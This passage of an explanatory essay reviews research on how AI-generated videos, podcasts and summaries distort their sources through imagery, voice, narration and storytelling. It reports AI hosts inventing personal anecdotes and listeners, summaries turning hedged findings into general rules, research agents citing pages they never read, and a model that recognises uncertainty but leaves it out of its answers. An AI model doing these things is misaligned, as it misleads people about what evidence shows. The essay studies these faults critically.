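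The risk is greater with a neutral source. The researchers also gave their planned images to an AI model that classified whole articles. With these images, the model was better at recognizing supportive and opposing articles than it was with the publishers' photos, but slightly worse at recognizing neutral ones. A picture chosen to show a position may suggest one even when the article takes none. The desk study is closer to a neutral article than to a campaign for standing desks, because it doesn't recommend buying anything.

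No study seems to have paired one narrated script with two sets of accurate generated images and measured what viewers believe, which is the experiment that would matter most for AI summaries. Evidence from news suggests that viewers' beliefs would differ by a few points at most, and perhaps not at all when the words are clear.

### What generators choose by default

In Lee and colleagues' system, a plan specified the frame, but most users of a video generator just upload a document and leave the software to choose everything else. *GLEaN* (2026), a paper about explaining the biases of image models to the public, uses the prompt "a portrait of person" as an example. Image models learn from captioned pictures, so they tend to fill the gaps in such a prompt with whatever usually appears in pictures with similar captions. For "office worker with back pain", that is probably a grimace and a hand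 on the spine, because stock photographers use these to make pain visible.

Drama and polish probably have other causes. A script written to be interesting will lead to prompts for interesting scenes, and developers train image models partly on which pictures people prefer. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,643 photograph-like AI images posted by social media accounts in 2022 and 2023. About two thirds showed people, and over 92% looked high in quality, often with professional staging and lighting. But people had requested these images and thought them worth posting, and nearly 60% contained surreal combinations, such as Pope Francis on a skateboard, so the sample doesn't show what the models produce by default. Measuring the defaults of current video tools would require giving them many documents without instructions and recording the images they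 produce.

Straight Arrow ran a small version of that test with news stories. Its article *Google’s new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos*, published soon after Google launched its 60-second videos in the summer of 2026, describes how the outlet gave NotebookLM links to five news stories, with no guidance, and showed the results to the reporters who had written them. The reporters mostly found them informative and often accurate, but said the videos missed nuance.

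Two of the writers objected to the look of the videos. Kennedy Sessions had written about legal settlements over abuse in New York prisons. Her video showed a grey hallway leading to a barred window, then a dingy room with a tattered sheet on a hospital bed, which she found "spooky, and kind of scary". She also said the video had removed any discussion of who was responsible for the harm. Grim pictures may suit a grim subject, but an empty room makes the building frightening without showing anyone who runs it.

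Mark Keierleber's story was about a blogger facing jail for texting a state senator a lewd picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek. The video used stark black-and-white footage that he said was better suited to a more hard-hitting story. It also included invented shots of state troopers, which raise the separate problem of images that look like evidence. The black-and-white style is a clearer example of framing because a checker couldn't call it false, yet it changes how serious the affair seems.

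Most of the other complaints concerned the script. Olivia Marble's article on federal solar loans included several perspectives, but the video made one of them the main story and dropped the counterarguments. Keaton Peters said a video about his article on Texas ranchers and a planned power line made the experience of one ranch look like "a universal truth". Pictures could reinforce this kind of selective emphasis, but it's unclear from these reports how much they did. Five stories are also too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, and nobody tested what ordinary viewers concluded.

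### Human editors frame too

Newspapers frame their subjects too, so they are not a neutral standard for judging these videos. Photographers decide where to point the camera, and editors decide which photo to print and how large. Caprini also analysed the lead photos of nearly 300,000 articles from 22 American outlets and found that left- and right-leaning outlets consistently chose different images. The outlets differed more in whom they showed than in how they portrayed those people, a difference that readers may find harder to notice. Some patterns depended on the topic. Pictures of fire and firefighters were more typical of Republican-leaning outlets in stories about security, but of Democratic-leaning ones in stories about the environment. For someone who reads only one partisan outlet, an AI-generated picture could be less slanted than the photos that outlet chooses.

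Framing also does not require intent, since Entman allowed for unconscious framing judgements from the start. With a generator, however, there may be nobody who compared the picture with the source. An editor who puts a tattered hospital sheet beside a prison story has presumably read the story and can explain or withdraw the choice. In Straight Arrow's test, the user supplied only a link, and people at Google had decided on the product's style and instructions before they knew what the source would be.

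Different editors have different habits, and Caprini suggests that comparing outlets helps readers notice a visual slant. If thousands of people turn documents into videos with one model, its default image choices can appear in all of them, so a second video from the same tool is a poor check on the first. This could matter even if each picture moves beliefs by only two points, because the errors would tend to go in the same direction.

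Users can regain some control by asking for particular pictures, or for a chart instead of people. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) asked people to rate interfaces that suggest images for prompts, including contested ones such as "a gun owner" or "a Syrian refugee". Showing several suggestions side by side would at least make it obvious that other pictures were possible. For the desk study, a user could ask for workers in pain as well as relaxed ones. But she would have to know enough about the study to see a reason for including both, and many people make a video because they haven't read the source.

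## Narration, synthetic voices and simulated conversation

Someone who makes a video because she hasn't read the source depends heavily on the narrator. The words may be the same as in a written summary, but speech adds three things: delivery (the pace, pitch, emphasis and emotion of the voice), sound quality, and social presence (the feeling that a person is there talking to you). Researchers have studied sound quality most thoroughly, although it is probably the least interesting of the three.

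### Delivery

A speaker's delivery can be good evidence of how far to trust a claim. A lecturer who knows her field slows down for an important caveat and sounds doubtful about a weak result. In the script about the desk study, stressing "preliminary" would warn listeners, while stressing "fell" would reassure them. Speech software can produce either version without assessing the study, so listeners who take a confident tone as a sign of expertise may believe more than the words justify.

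*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested synthetic female Mandarin voices designed to steer people towards a particular choice. In a question-answering task, an authoritative tone raised the share of people who made that choice from 22.7% to 77.3%, and a more intense version did not raise it further. In a shopping task, an emotional voice raised the average intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but an exaggerated version had no reliable effect. An urgent voice lowered trust from 4.78 to 3.85. A friendly voice raised trust in one setting but lowered it in another, where people found it too casual.

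A jump of 55 percentage points is far larger than any effect in the experiments with pictures. However, people with no strong preference may switch options for a slight reason, so the same voice could have much less effect on how likely they think a claim is to be true.

### Sound quality

Clear speech is easy to take in, and listeners may mistake this ease for a sign of truth, as they seem to with decorative pictures. Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, tested this by degrading recordings of scientists' speech. According to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), 97 people watched short excerpts from two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor. When the sound was poor, they rated the talk worse, the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. Another 99 people gave similar ratings to radio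 interviews with a geneticist and a physicist. Schwarz told Scientific American's Intagliata, in *Bad Audio Can Hurt a Scientist's Credibility*, that listeners also found the same clip less convincing when the sound was poor.

In *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) found that listeners judged speakers less favourably when they seemed to be using a cheap microphone, even if the voice was obviously computer-generated. They took care to make the good and bad recordings equally understandable, so that missed words would not explain the difference. Scholl told Michigan Public (2025) that each person heard only one recording, so listeners apparently don't need a good recording for comparison to judge a speaker less favourably on a bad one. By contrast, decorative photos had no detectable effect when each person saw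 claims only with photos or only without them.

Audio quality can also affect how people use evidence. In three experiments with 593 people, Bild et al. (2023) found that listeners gave less weight to a witness's account when the audio was poor. Warning people about the bias may not help much. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, candidates seemed more employable in videos with good sound and pictures (d = 0.44 across two experiments), and the difference was just as large in the experiment that included a warning.

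A mild audio fault may not harm credibility, though. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) added a slight echo to an educational video and found no significant loss of credibility.

AI narration usually sounds studio-recorded, while a researcher's own talk may have been recorded from the back of a lecture hall. Someone who hears both could trust the AI version more just because it sounds better. But these experiments all compared good sound with bad. They show that bad sound makes people less convinced, but they did not test whether clean narration makes listeners surer than people who read the same words.

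### Two hosts who always agree

In a podcast with two hosts, the speakers can also agree with each other. If two experts read the desk study separately and both were impressed, their agreement would be some evidence that the study is good. Agreement between hosts that one system generated from one document provides no such evidence, but it may sound much the same.

Rettberg found that NotebookLM's default podcasts pair a male-sounding host with a female-sounding one, and that across 20 podcasts the two spoke for almost the same length of time. They swap the roles of explaining and asking more or less at random, and apart from pitch they are so alike that transcription software couldn't tell them apart. They talk over each other with "right", "yeah" and "exactly", and are enthusiastic about everything, including an 1817 chemistry textbook, which they called "mind blowing". They ask questions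 about a source but never object to its claims, and they close by urging the listener to keep asking questions. Rettberg calls this style "synthetic intimacy" because it copies the warmth of human podcasts without a person or a community behind it.

The hosts also refer to experiences and people that don't exist. When Rettberg uploaded a Norwegian joke, a host said that "one of our listeners" had sent it in. In another podcast, during a discussion of how the brain overlooks things, a host said she had once been so absorbed in her phone that she walked straight past a friend. "I swear this happened," she added, and her co-host agreed "100%". This was the only personal anecdote Rettberg found, and it presents an invented experience as support for a general claim.

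That anecdote came from one of the 20 podcasts about a blank page. In the one where the hosts read out parts of the template, they introduced their subject as "topic redacted, awaiting remaining source material", chatted about how exciting it was and praised the document for being specific. A host then cautioned that it was "offering one particular perspective on topic redacted". A blank page contains nothing to praise or doubt, so the system must have produced both the praise and the caution.

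Rettberg notes that the hosts often sound unsure, with phrases such as "I think they might be". This is troubling because listeners could reasonably assume that the hedge comes from the source. But if the hosts sound equally unsure about every document, listeners can't learn anything about a particular document from that doubt.

Rettberg's close reading is good evidence of what the software produces, but she didn't study listeners. People may hear the hosts' agreement as a second opinion or ignore it as radio patter. She also chose unusual sources to expose the template and generated all the podcasts in the original "Deep Dive" format, so her examples can't show how often an ordinary paper gets this treatment today.

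In interviews for *GenPod* (2024), a project on AI-generated news podcasts, people said that dialogue helped them feel a connection. One thought that AI "has no personal bias", and another said this made it sound professional and credible. If many listeners share that view, they may trust a podcast because of a neutrality it doesn't have. However, the interviews covered only a few people and were done to help design a product.

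Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came closer to measuring an effect on belief. They had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. The AI argued for one side, argued for the other or had no instruction to take a side. Nearly all the conversations contained social sycophancy, in which the AI flatters or accommodates the user. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed. The result suggests that a pleasant manner matters less than the arguments, although there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. Podcast hosts agree with each other rather than with the listener, which could have a different effect.

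### Checking while listening

A reader who wonders whether the desk study had a control group can look back up the page and may find a citation there. A listener can rewind, as Rettberg points out, but has to find the right moment and still won't hear a reference.

Participants in an experiment by Wang, He and colleagues (2026), reported in *From SERPs to Sound*, liked being able to listen to podcasts while driving or cooking, but complained that they couldn't verify the sources. Someone who is driving also can't easily look anything up. False impressions are more likely to last when claims are hard to check, although the difficulty doesn't by itself make the claims more convincing. Wang and colleagues suggest pairing podcasts with the evidence for each claim, and note that some platforms already put links in their transcripts.

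### Podcasts compared with search results

The experiment compared podcasts with search results, which are easier to check. The 483 participants, all in the United States, each considered one controversial statement, such as "Obesity is a disease" or "Abortion should be legal". Half listened to a NotebookLM podcast and then used a page of search results, and the others did the reverse. They rated their agreement with the statement from −3 to +3 before, between and after the two. For each participant, the podcast and search results both favoured the statement, both opposed it or were both balanced.

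Wang and colleagues report that attitudes changed more when the podcast came first, though the effect was small (d = 0.10). Their analysis doesn't support this conclusion. The number they rely on from their statistical model is the difference between the two groups' attitudes before anyone had heard or read anything. The tests of whether attitudes changed by different amounts found no significant difference. Simple counts of what happened to people's attitudes were also very similar in the two groups.

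| Attitude by the end | Podcast first (243 people) | Search results first (240 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Stronger | 24.3% | 25.8% |
| Weaker | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Switched sides | 17.7% | 15.4% |

One result suggests that podcasts may have had an effect. Among people who started with a podcast, one that favoured the statement raised agreement by 0.64 points more than a balanced one did (95% interval 0.02 to 1.25). Among those who started with search results, favourable results had no detectable effect. But the podcast result was one of eight such comparisons, so it is quite possibly due to chance, and the interaction between the order of the media and the slant of the content was not significant at that stage.

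Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that voices persuade people. The search page always included both sides, and the researchers slanted it only by changing the order of the results. They slanted the podcasts by telling NotebookLM to focus on the sources that took one side. The podcasts therefore differed from the search results in content, as well as in having voices, a conversation and nothing to click on. Wang and colleagues cite earlier preliminary work that found no significant difference between the two media's effects on attitudes. To isolate the effect of the voice, an experiment would have to give one group the podcast and another its transcript.

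### Video compared with a transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) compared video with text in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 messages, of which 48 were political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, a person watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or received no information.

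Video made people more confident that the events in a message had really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid clips. It increased agreement with the message's main claim much less, by 0.08 and 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, video would add five or six points to belief that the events happened and about two to agreement with the claim.

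In one clip, Senator Bernie Sanders argued for free public college. Participants rated whether he had said this and, separately, whether they agreed with him. Footage of Sanders saying something is good evidence that he said it, so some of the extra confidence was justified. For the desk study video, the equivalent questions are whether the pilot took place and whether standing desks reduce back pain. Persuasive distortion concerns the second kind of question, where the experiment suggests an effect of a couple of points.

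Two points is a small difference, but sound and pictures together added about as much as the text did, since the transcripts raised agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with no message. The transcripts included descriptions of camera shots, which made them clumsier than ordinary articles and probably exaggerated the advantage of video. Because the videos differed from the transcripts in voices, faces, music and footage, Wittenberg and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. The videos also showed real people, unlike most AI summaries.

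### Do synthetic presenters put viewers off?

The evidence so far applies to synthetic voices only if they work roughly like human ones. Wegmann and colleagues found that a synthetic voice can have the opposite effect when combined with a synthetic face. They filmed an actor explaining viruses, measles and Zika for seven and a half minutes, then used AI to replace the actor's face, voice or both. The 365 participants in the analysis rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.18 for the original video and 5.64 when both the face and the voice were synthetic, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This is larger than most of the effects of pictures in earlier experiments. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not lower the average significantly.

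Disbelief may not explain all of this drop. A synthetic presenter isn't authentic, so a viewer could give a low rating for authenticity and still believe what the presenter said about measles. If only the authenticity rating had changed, it would have needed to fall by about 1.6 points to lower the average of the three ratings by 0.54. Participants also learned about as much from the synthetic versions as from the original. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites other experiments in which people learned similar amounts from AI-generated and human-made instructional videos. Viewers may therefore remember what a presenter told them even when they find the video less credible.

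The version with only a synthetic voice is the most relevant to a narrated slideshow with no presenter on screen. It tested the sound of the voice more than its delivery, because the software converted the actor's recording instead of reading a script aloud, which probably preserved the actor's pauses and emphasis.

Wegmann and colleagues ran this experiment in September 2023, pasting an animated portrait only 256 pixels wide over the actor's face. More than half of the viewers of the fully synthetic version thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of viewers of the original. Viewers who suspected alteration tended to give lower credibility ratings (a correlation of −0.40), though disliking a video may also have made viewers quicker to suspect alteration.

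Newer synthetic voices are harder to tell from human ones. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people correctly identified an AI voice only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought a clone and the person it imitated were the same speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) also found clones realistic, but they didn't sound more human than real people, whereas some AI-generated faces do look more human than real ones. Some difference may remain, since the 40 Chinese listeners in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) rated human voices higher than clones.

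Any penalty from audible or visible faults has therefore probably shrunk. People who generate a summary themselves know that the voice is synthetic, but that knowledge alone may not make them much more sceptical, since AI labels on written arguments had little effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Nobody seems to have repeated Wegmann's comparison with the voices and faces available in 2026, so its result is weak evidence about current tools.

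### Reporters listen to their own stories

Straight Arrow followed its test of short videos with one of podcasts. In *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, four journalists listened to NotebookLM podcasts about articles they had written. Three said the tone had changed. Miranda Dunlap, who had written about a community's fight over a flood relief plan, heard "a ton of shock" throughout the 18 minutes, although only some of her story was shocking. A technology reporter at 404 Media had covered AI pornography based on the Vatican's anime mascot, and said the podcast ridiculed the church, which his article did not do. Gabriela Flores had written a neutral story about two infrastructure projects in New York. She thought the podcast sided with the protesters and magnified the negative.

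Jess Craig, Straight Arrow's health reporter, had a different experience. She deliberately chose a nuanced article about how parents decide about vaccines, and found that the podcast covered the article's range of views without leading the listener to a conclusion. Podcasts on sensitive subjects evidently aren't always slanted, but four podcasts are too few to tell how often they are.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the voices. A reader of the transcript would also see the word "crazy," but the pauses and chuckles that Flores noticed exist only in the audio. They made the hosts sound so human that she needed about three minutes to register that they were AI, even though she knew what she was listening to. Parsa Hejabi, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, told Straight Arrow that voice, music and pacing can each introduce an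 emotional framing that the source lacks. An experiment could test the effect of voice by having the same script read in an excited voice and in a flat one.

Dunlap said that podcasts like this wouldn't save her much time, because she would still feel the need to check everything against the source. She had noticed a long digression about disaster insurance being a scam, which wasn't in her article. Someone who hadn't read the article would have heard the same two friendly hosts move from her reporting to the digression, with no change of voice to mark the shift.

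## How storytelling changes what a source seems to say

Dunlap could point to the digression about insurance because it wasn't in her article, but most of what turns a source into a story is harder to spot. A scriptwriter, human or AI, decides which facts to include, which comes first, what caused what and how the story ends. The desk study has no characters, turning point or established cause, so a writer who wants a story has to find them elsewhere.

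### Eight narrative choices

The table applies one choice at a time to the desk study. The last column shows whether someone could mark an error in the new version by comparing it with the study.

| Choice | Plain account | Story version | Can a checker mark an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Pain fell by an average of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval that includes no change. | Pain fell by an average of 0.6 points. | No. What remains is accurate. |
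| Order | In a pilot with no control group, pain fell by 0.6 points. | Pain fell by 0.6 points. The pilot had no control group. | No. The facts are the same. |
| Causal connective | They used standing desks, and their pain fell. | They used standing desks, so their pain fell. | Yes. The study can't show that the desks caused the fall. |
| Protagonist | 120 office workers took part. | Maria could barely sit through a meeting. | Yes. The study describes no individual. |
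| Suspense and resolution | Pain fell by an average of 0.6 points. | Could a new desk help? Twelve weeks later, the results were in: pain had fallen by 0.6 points. | No. But listeners will take the number as a "yes". |
| Analogy | The average fall was 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. | It was like taking a stone out of your shoe. | Hardly. It suggests complete relief without stating it. |
| Claim of importance | The authors call the result preliminary. | This is a game changer for office workers. | Yes. Nothing in the study supports it. |
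| Dropped hedge | In this pilot, pain fell after workers began using standing desks. | Pain falls when workers use standing desks. | Yes. One pilot has become a general rule. |

A small change of wording can move a choice from one group to the other. "Picture someone who can barely sit through a meeting" doesn't describe an invented person as real, so a checker would have to let it pass, but listeners would probably imagine much the same person as Maria. Claims of importance are also hard to check, since "this could be a game changer" is almost impossible to refute. Such claims seem to be common in AI podcasts. In *AI-generated podcast about the Global Watersheds App*, one user complained that NotebookLM's hosts treat everything as a "big deal".

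The causal connective "so" distorts the source most here, because causes turn a list of events into a story. Removing it doesn't fully solve the problem, since people who hear that workers got new desks and then felt better tend to infer that the desks caused the improvement. The reordered summaries that Zheng and colleagues tested worked the same way.

### Why an absorbing story might persuade

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade by absorbing people. They called this absorption narrative transportation, a state in which attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the story's events. In their best-known experiments, students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. They rated how absorbed they had been, then answered questions on subjects the story touched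 on, such as how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

Readers who were more absorbed in the story gave answers closer to what it implied, and whether Green and Brock presented it as fact or fiction made no clear difference. When asked to mark anything that seemed false, the absorbed readers marked less. People usually resist a persuasive message by thinking of objections, and absorbed readers may have less attention to spare for that and less wish to interrupt the story. But readers who already feared attacks like the one in the story may also have found it more gripping, so the link doesn't prove that absorption changed what they believed.

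Later reviews also suggest that stories can make people less critical of a message. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis, found that people who were more absorbed in a story had fewer critical thoughts. *Overcoming Resistance Through Narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) found that stories met somewhat less resistance than other kinds of messages.

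Estimates of how much stories persuade depend heavily on what the stories are compared with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors*, found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, or about seven points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. That figure includes the effect of whatever people learned from the story's content. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) came closer to measuring the effect of storytelling alone in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, which compared stories with non-narrative messages and found a correlation of 0.06, or about two and a half points on the same scale. The effect was detectable for stories in audio and video but not in print. This raises some concern about podcasts and videos,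 although the audio and video studies may have differed from the print studies in more than the medium.

An AI summary is also only partly a story. The experiments mostly used stories with characters and plots, while a typical podcast about a paper has two hosts who raise a question, build up to a finding and then marvel at it. Listeners are probably less absorbed in that than in a murder story, so two or three points may be too high an estimate for an ordinary podcast. A cinematic video that follows Maria from her aching back to her garden would be closer to the stories used in the experiments.

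### Endings that go beyond the paper

According to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM*, NotebookLM's podcasts are "designed to be an objective reflection of your source content". In October 2025, Ian Flynn and Sean Peters published a test of this claim, *The Usefulness of NotebookLM's Audio Overview for Planetary Scientists*. They made podcasts from three papers about volcanism on Mars: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review.

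Every podcast contained errors, always at the end, according to Pittwire's *AI-generated 'podcasts' are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*. One paper had identified a volcanic feature, and the hosts went from that to the presence of liquid water and the possibility of life, which the paper had not concluded. Other errors were subtler and harder for non-experts to notice. Flynn and Peters also praised aspects of the podcasts, including their plain language and creative, fairly accurate analogies.

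The position of the errors fits a narrative explanation. Audiences expect a science story to end with what the findings mean, and with Mars the familiar answer is life. The podcast on nuclear clocks also went wrong when the hosts turned to the study's implications. But errors could also build up over a long script as each turn relies on earlier ones, or the model could run out of material from the paper before the podcast is long enough. Three podcasts from one field can't separate these explanations. Requesting the same podcast without a closing discussion of implications would help, because errors caused by length should still appear.

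A summary may also end more hopefully than its source. In one part of *Lost Before Translation*, a Gemini model passed on an anxious post about a new job 100 times, each time to another copy of itself. At the end, 96% of the versions were still mainly anxious. When the researchers then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, only 27% were still mainly anxious and 55% had become mainly hopeful. A language model made these classifications, and a personal post is very different from a scientific paper, but the result suggests that a model may make a message more hopeful just because a person will read it.

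*GenPod* tested how a more hopeful version of the same news affects listeners. It used the same articles, about food delivery workers and about sports fans during the Olympics, to generate two podcasts of just under four minutes. The voices and music were identical, but the "constructive" podcast emphasized solutions, while the other concentrated on problems and conflict. Each of the 65 listeners heard one. A combined score for negative emotions fell by an average of 2.4 points after the constructive podcast and rose by 0.5 after the other. The constructive podcast also made listeners feel more able to help delivery workers (4.85 compared with 4.16 on a seven-point scale), but it had no clear effect on positive emotions or on how able they felt to change fan culture.

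The experiment didn't measure what listeners believed about either subject, so it can't show persuasive distortion. It also varied which facts each script included, so the results may reflect the choice of facts as well as the tone. However, one listener said in an interview that the positive tone made the trouble among sports fans seem less serious than it was. A hopeful ending to a summary of the desk study might likewise make the study's lack of a control group seem less serious.

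### How one study becomes a general rule

Dropping hedges is the narrative choice with the most evidence from studies of AI. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in scientific texts and their AI summaries: generics, which describe a whole category without "some" or "most" ("Standing desks reduce back pain"); findings in the present tense ("back pain falls"); and recommendations ("Offices should buy standing desks"). They define a summary as overgeneralized when it contains one of these and the original doesn't.

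Changing a few words can alter what a source seems to say. In one abstract, an operation on veins in the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, it "is a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contain at least one broad conclusion. One prompt only asked for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

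| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they guess that it resembles telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely to generalize than the original abstracts. The Claude models' summaries were not, but those by the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 40 broad conclusions, compared with 20 in the originals, so there may still have been a difference.

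Summaries can be short without overgeneralizing. For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with ones by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries generalized about as much as the articles did, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the experts'. Journalists or press officers might have done worse than these experts, who were writing for colleagues. A broad conclusion is sometimes justified, but the researchers judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, so this was a test of faithfulness.

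Broad wording matters because the public takes it more literally than scientists do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged these conclusions more widely applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A researcher may read "Standing desks reduce back pain" as shorthand for the result of one pilot, while a listener may expect a standing desk to help her own back.

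### Do newer models do better?

The newest models in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison date from early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Later studies used different tasks, so they can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen, but the problem clearly persists.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, came closest to isolating the effect of a storytelling style. They gave five mostly small models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version for *The New York Times*. Another model judged whether the new sentence was more or less certain than the original. A small Claude 4.5 model changed the certainty of 48% of the sentences when it paraphrased them and 75% when it rewrote them as news. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 38% and 44%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In the news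 versions, the Claude and Gemini models often used phrases such as "Scientists have" with strong verbs such as "discovered", which are hard to combine with a hedge such as "may".

A news style made models distort certainty more, but they do so even when nobody asks them for a story. The 129 human raters who checked the method agreed with one another only weakly on such judgments, though the model's verdicts matched their average better than a typical rater's did.

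Larger and more recent models also overstate findings when they combine many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI research reports with everything in the documents the reports cited. A conclusion is "smoothed" if it is more decisive or broader than the evidence allows. For example, one report included the claim that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, when the documents showed only that the technique could reduce it. Depending on the question set, a quarter or slightly more of the conclusions by GPT Sol 5.6 were materially smoothed, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are rough, because a human annotator agreed with the automatic judge on only 62% of the conclusions it had flagged.

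The smoothing happened partly because the models hadn't read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results. When the researchers gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced it nearly as much. This result is more encouraging than that of the 2025 accuracy prompt, which backfired. The difference may be due to more specific instructions or newer models. A tool such as Gemini Notebook already has the uploaded document, so it might still need better instructions.

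Reading the source doesn't always make a summary faithful, however. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them before. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps between their judgments and their written answers. When Zyskind built a fixed answer from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, the share that plainly called the question unstudied rose from 8% to 95%. The study tested questions about a field, not summaries of one paper, but its results suggest that a model can recognize uncertainty and still leave it out when it writes.

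### What happens to a hedge in retelling

A summary often passes through more than one model. Someone may ask a chatbot to shorten a paper, upload the result to make a podcast, and then post an AI-written description of the podcast. *Lost Before Translation* studied an extreme version of this, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash retold a text 100 times, with instructions at each step to share the important parts.

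Hedges were among the first things to disappear. When a short news article about library renovations was retold, half of the hedged statements were gone after one retelling, while the name of the city survived every time. In the original article, a councillor warned that the renovation might exceed its budget and pointed to an earlier parks project that had overrun by 40%. One final version left out both the councillor and the parks project, and turned his comparison into a forecast of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" for the library.

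Retelling also made some texts less confident. The researchers wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to extremely assertive. Over 100 retellings, the hedged texts became more assertive and the assertive ones less so, until all of them expressed about the same moderate confidence. About 200 people then read one hedged and one assertive text, either both original or both retold. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for the retold versions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

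| Statement | Hedged text | Assertive text |
|---|---|---|
| The author is credible. | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| I trust the information. | +0.74 | +1.18 |
| The text is convincing. | +1.04 | +0.52 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate. | +1.02 | +0.76 |
| I would consider using sweeteners. | −0.40 (could be chance) | 0.00 |
| I would share this. | +1.01 | +0.54 |

Retelling therefore made both texts more credible without making people more positive about sweeteners. It also made people more willing to share the information, and sharing it would lead to more retelling.

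The texts suggest that only some of these increases are cause for alarm. The assertive original called the benefits of sweeteners "an irrefutable fact". Its retold version was one modest sentence about why people use them, and readers were right to trust that more. The hedged original was so full of doubt that it was hard to read. It mentioned only "scattered observations" and said only that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". Its retold version began with "Recent research suggests" and said that people make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. Here, readers gave more credit to research that the source had never mentioned. The retold text also argued against relying on sweeteners, so anyone it persuaded would have become less willing to use them.

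The experiment compared one retold version of each text with an original that few people would write, so it can't show how much credibility an ordinary summary gains. A single retelling is also much more common than a hundred. But most of the damage to hedges may happen in the early retellings. When Belem and colleagues had a small Claude model paraphrase radiology findings repeatedly, it had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five.

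### What stories do well

A summary can still use stories. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined data from more than 33,000 people and found that participants understood and remembered stories better than essays. Someone who gives up on a scientific paper after the first page will miss any caveats that come later, so a story may be the only version that reaches her.

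A story can also explain a method better than a list of facts can. "The researchers had nobody at ordinary desks to compare with" describes a situation people can picture, whereas "no control group" means little to those who haven't learned the term. If the story helps listeners see why the comparison matters, they should be less sure that the desks work.

People remember the invented parts of a story as well as the true ones. A listener could easily remember Maria for longer than they remember the interval. The value of making a source memorable therefore depends on how well the contents of the plot are chosen.

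### Keeping the doubt in the plot

In the original script about the desk study, the caveats come in the last sentence. Anyone who wanted to save four seconds could cut it, and the rest would still make sense. A better script would make the doubt part of what happens:

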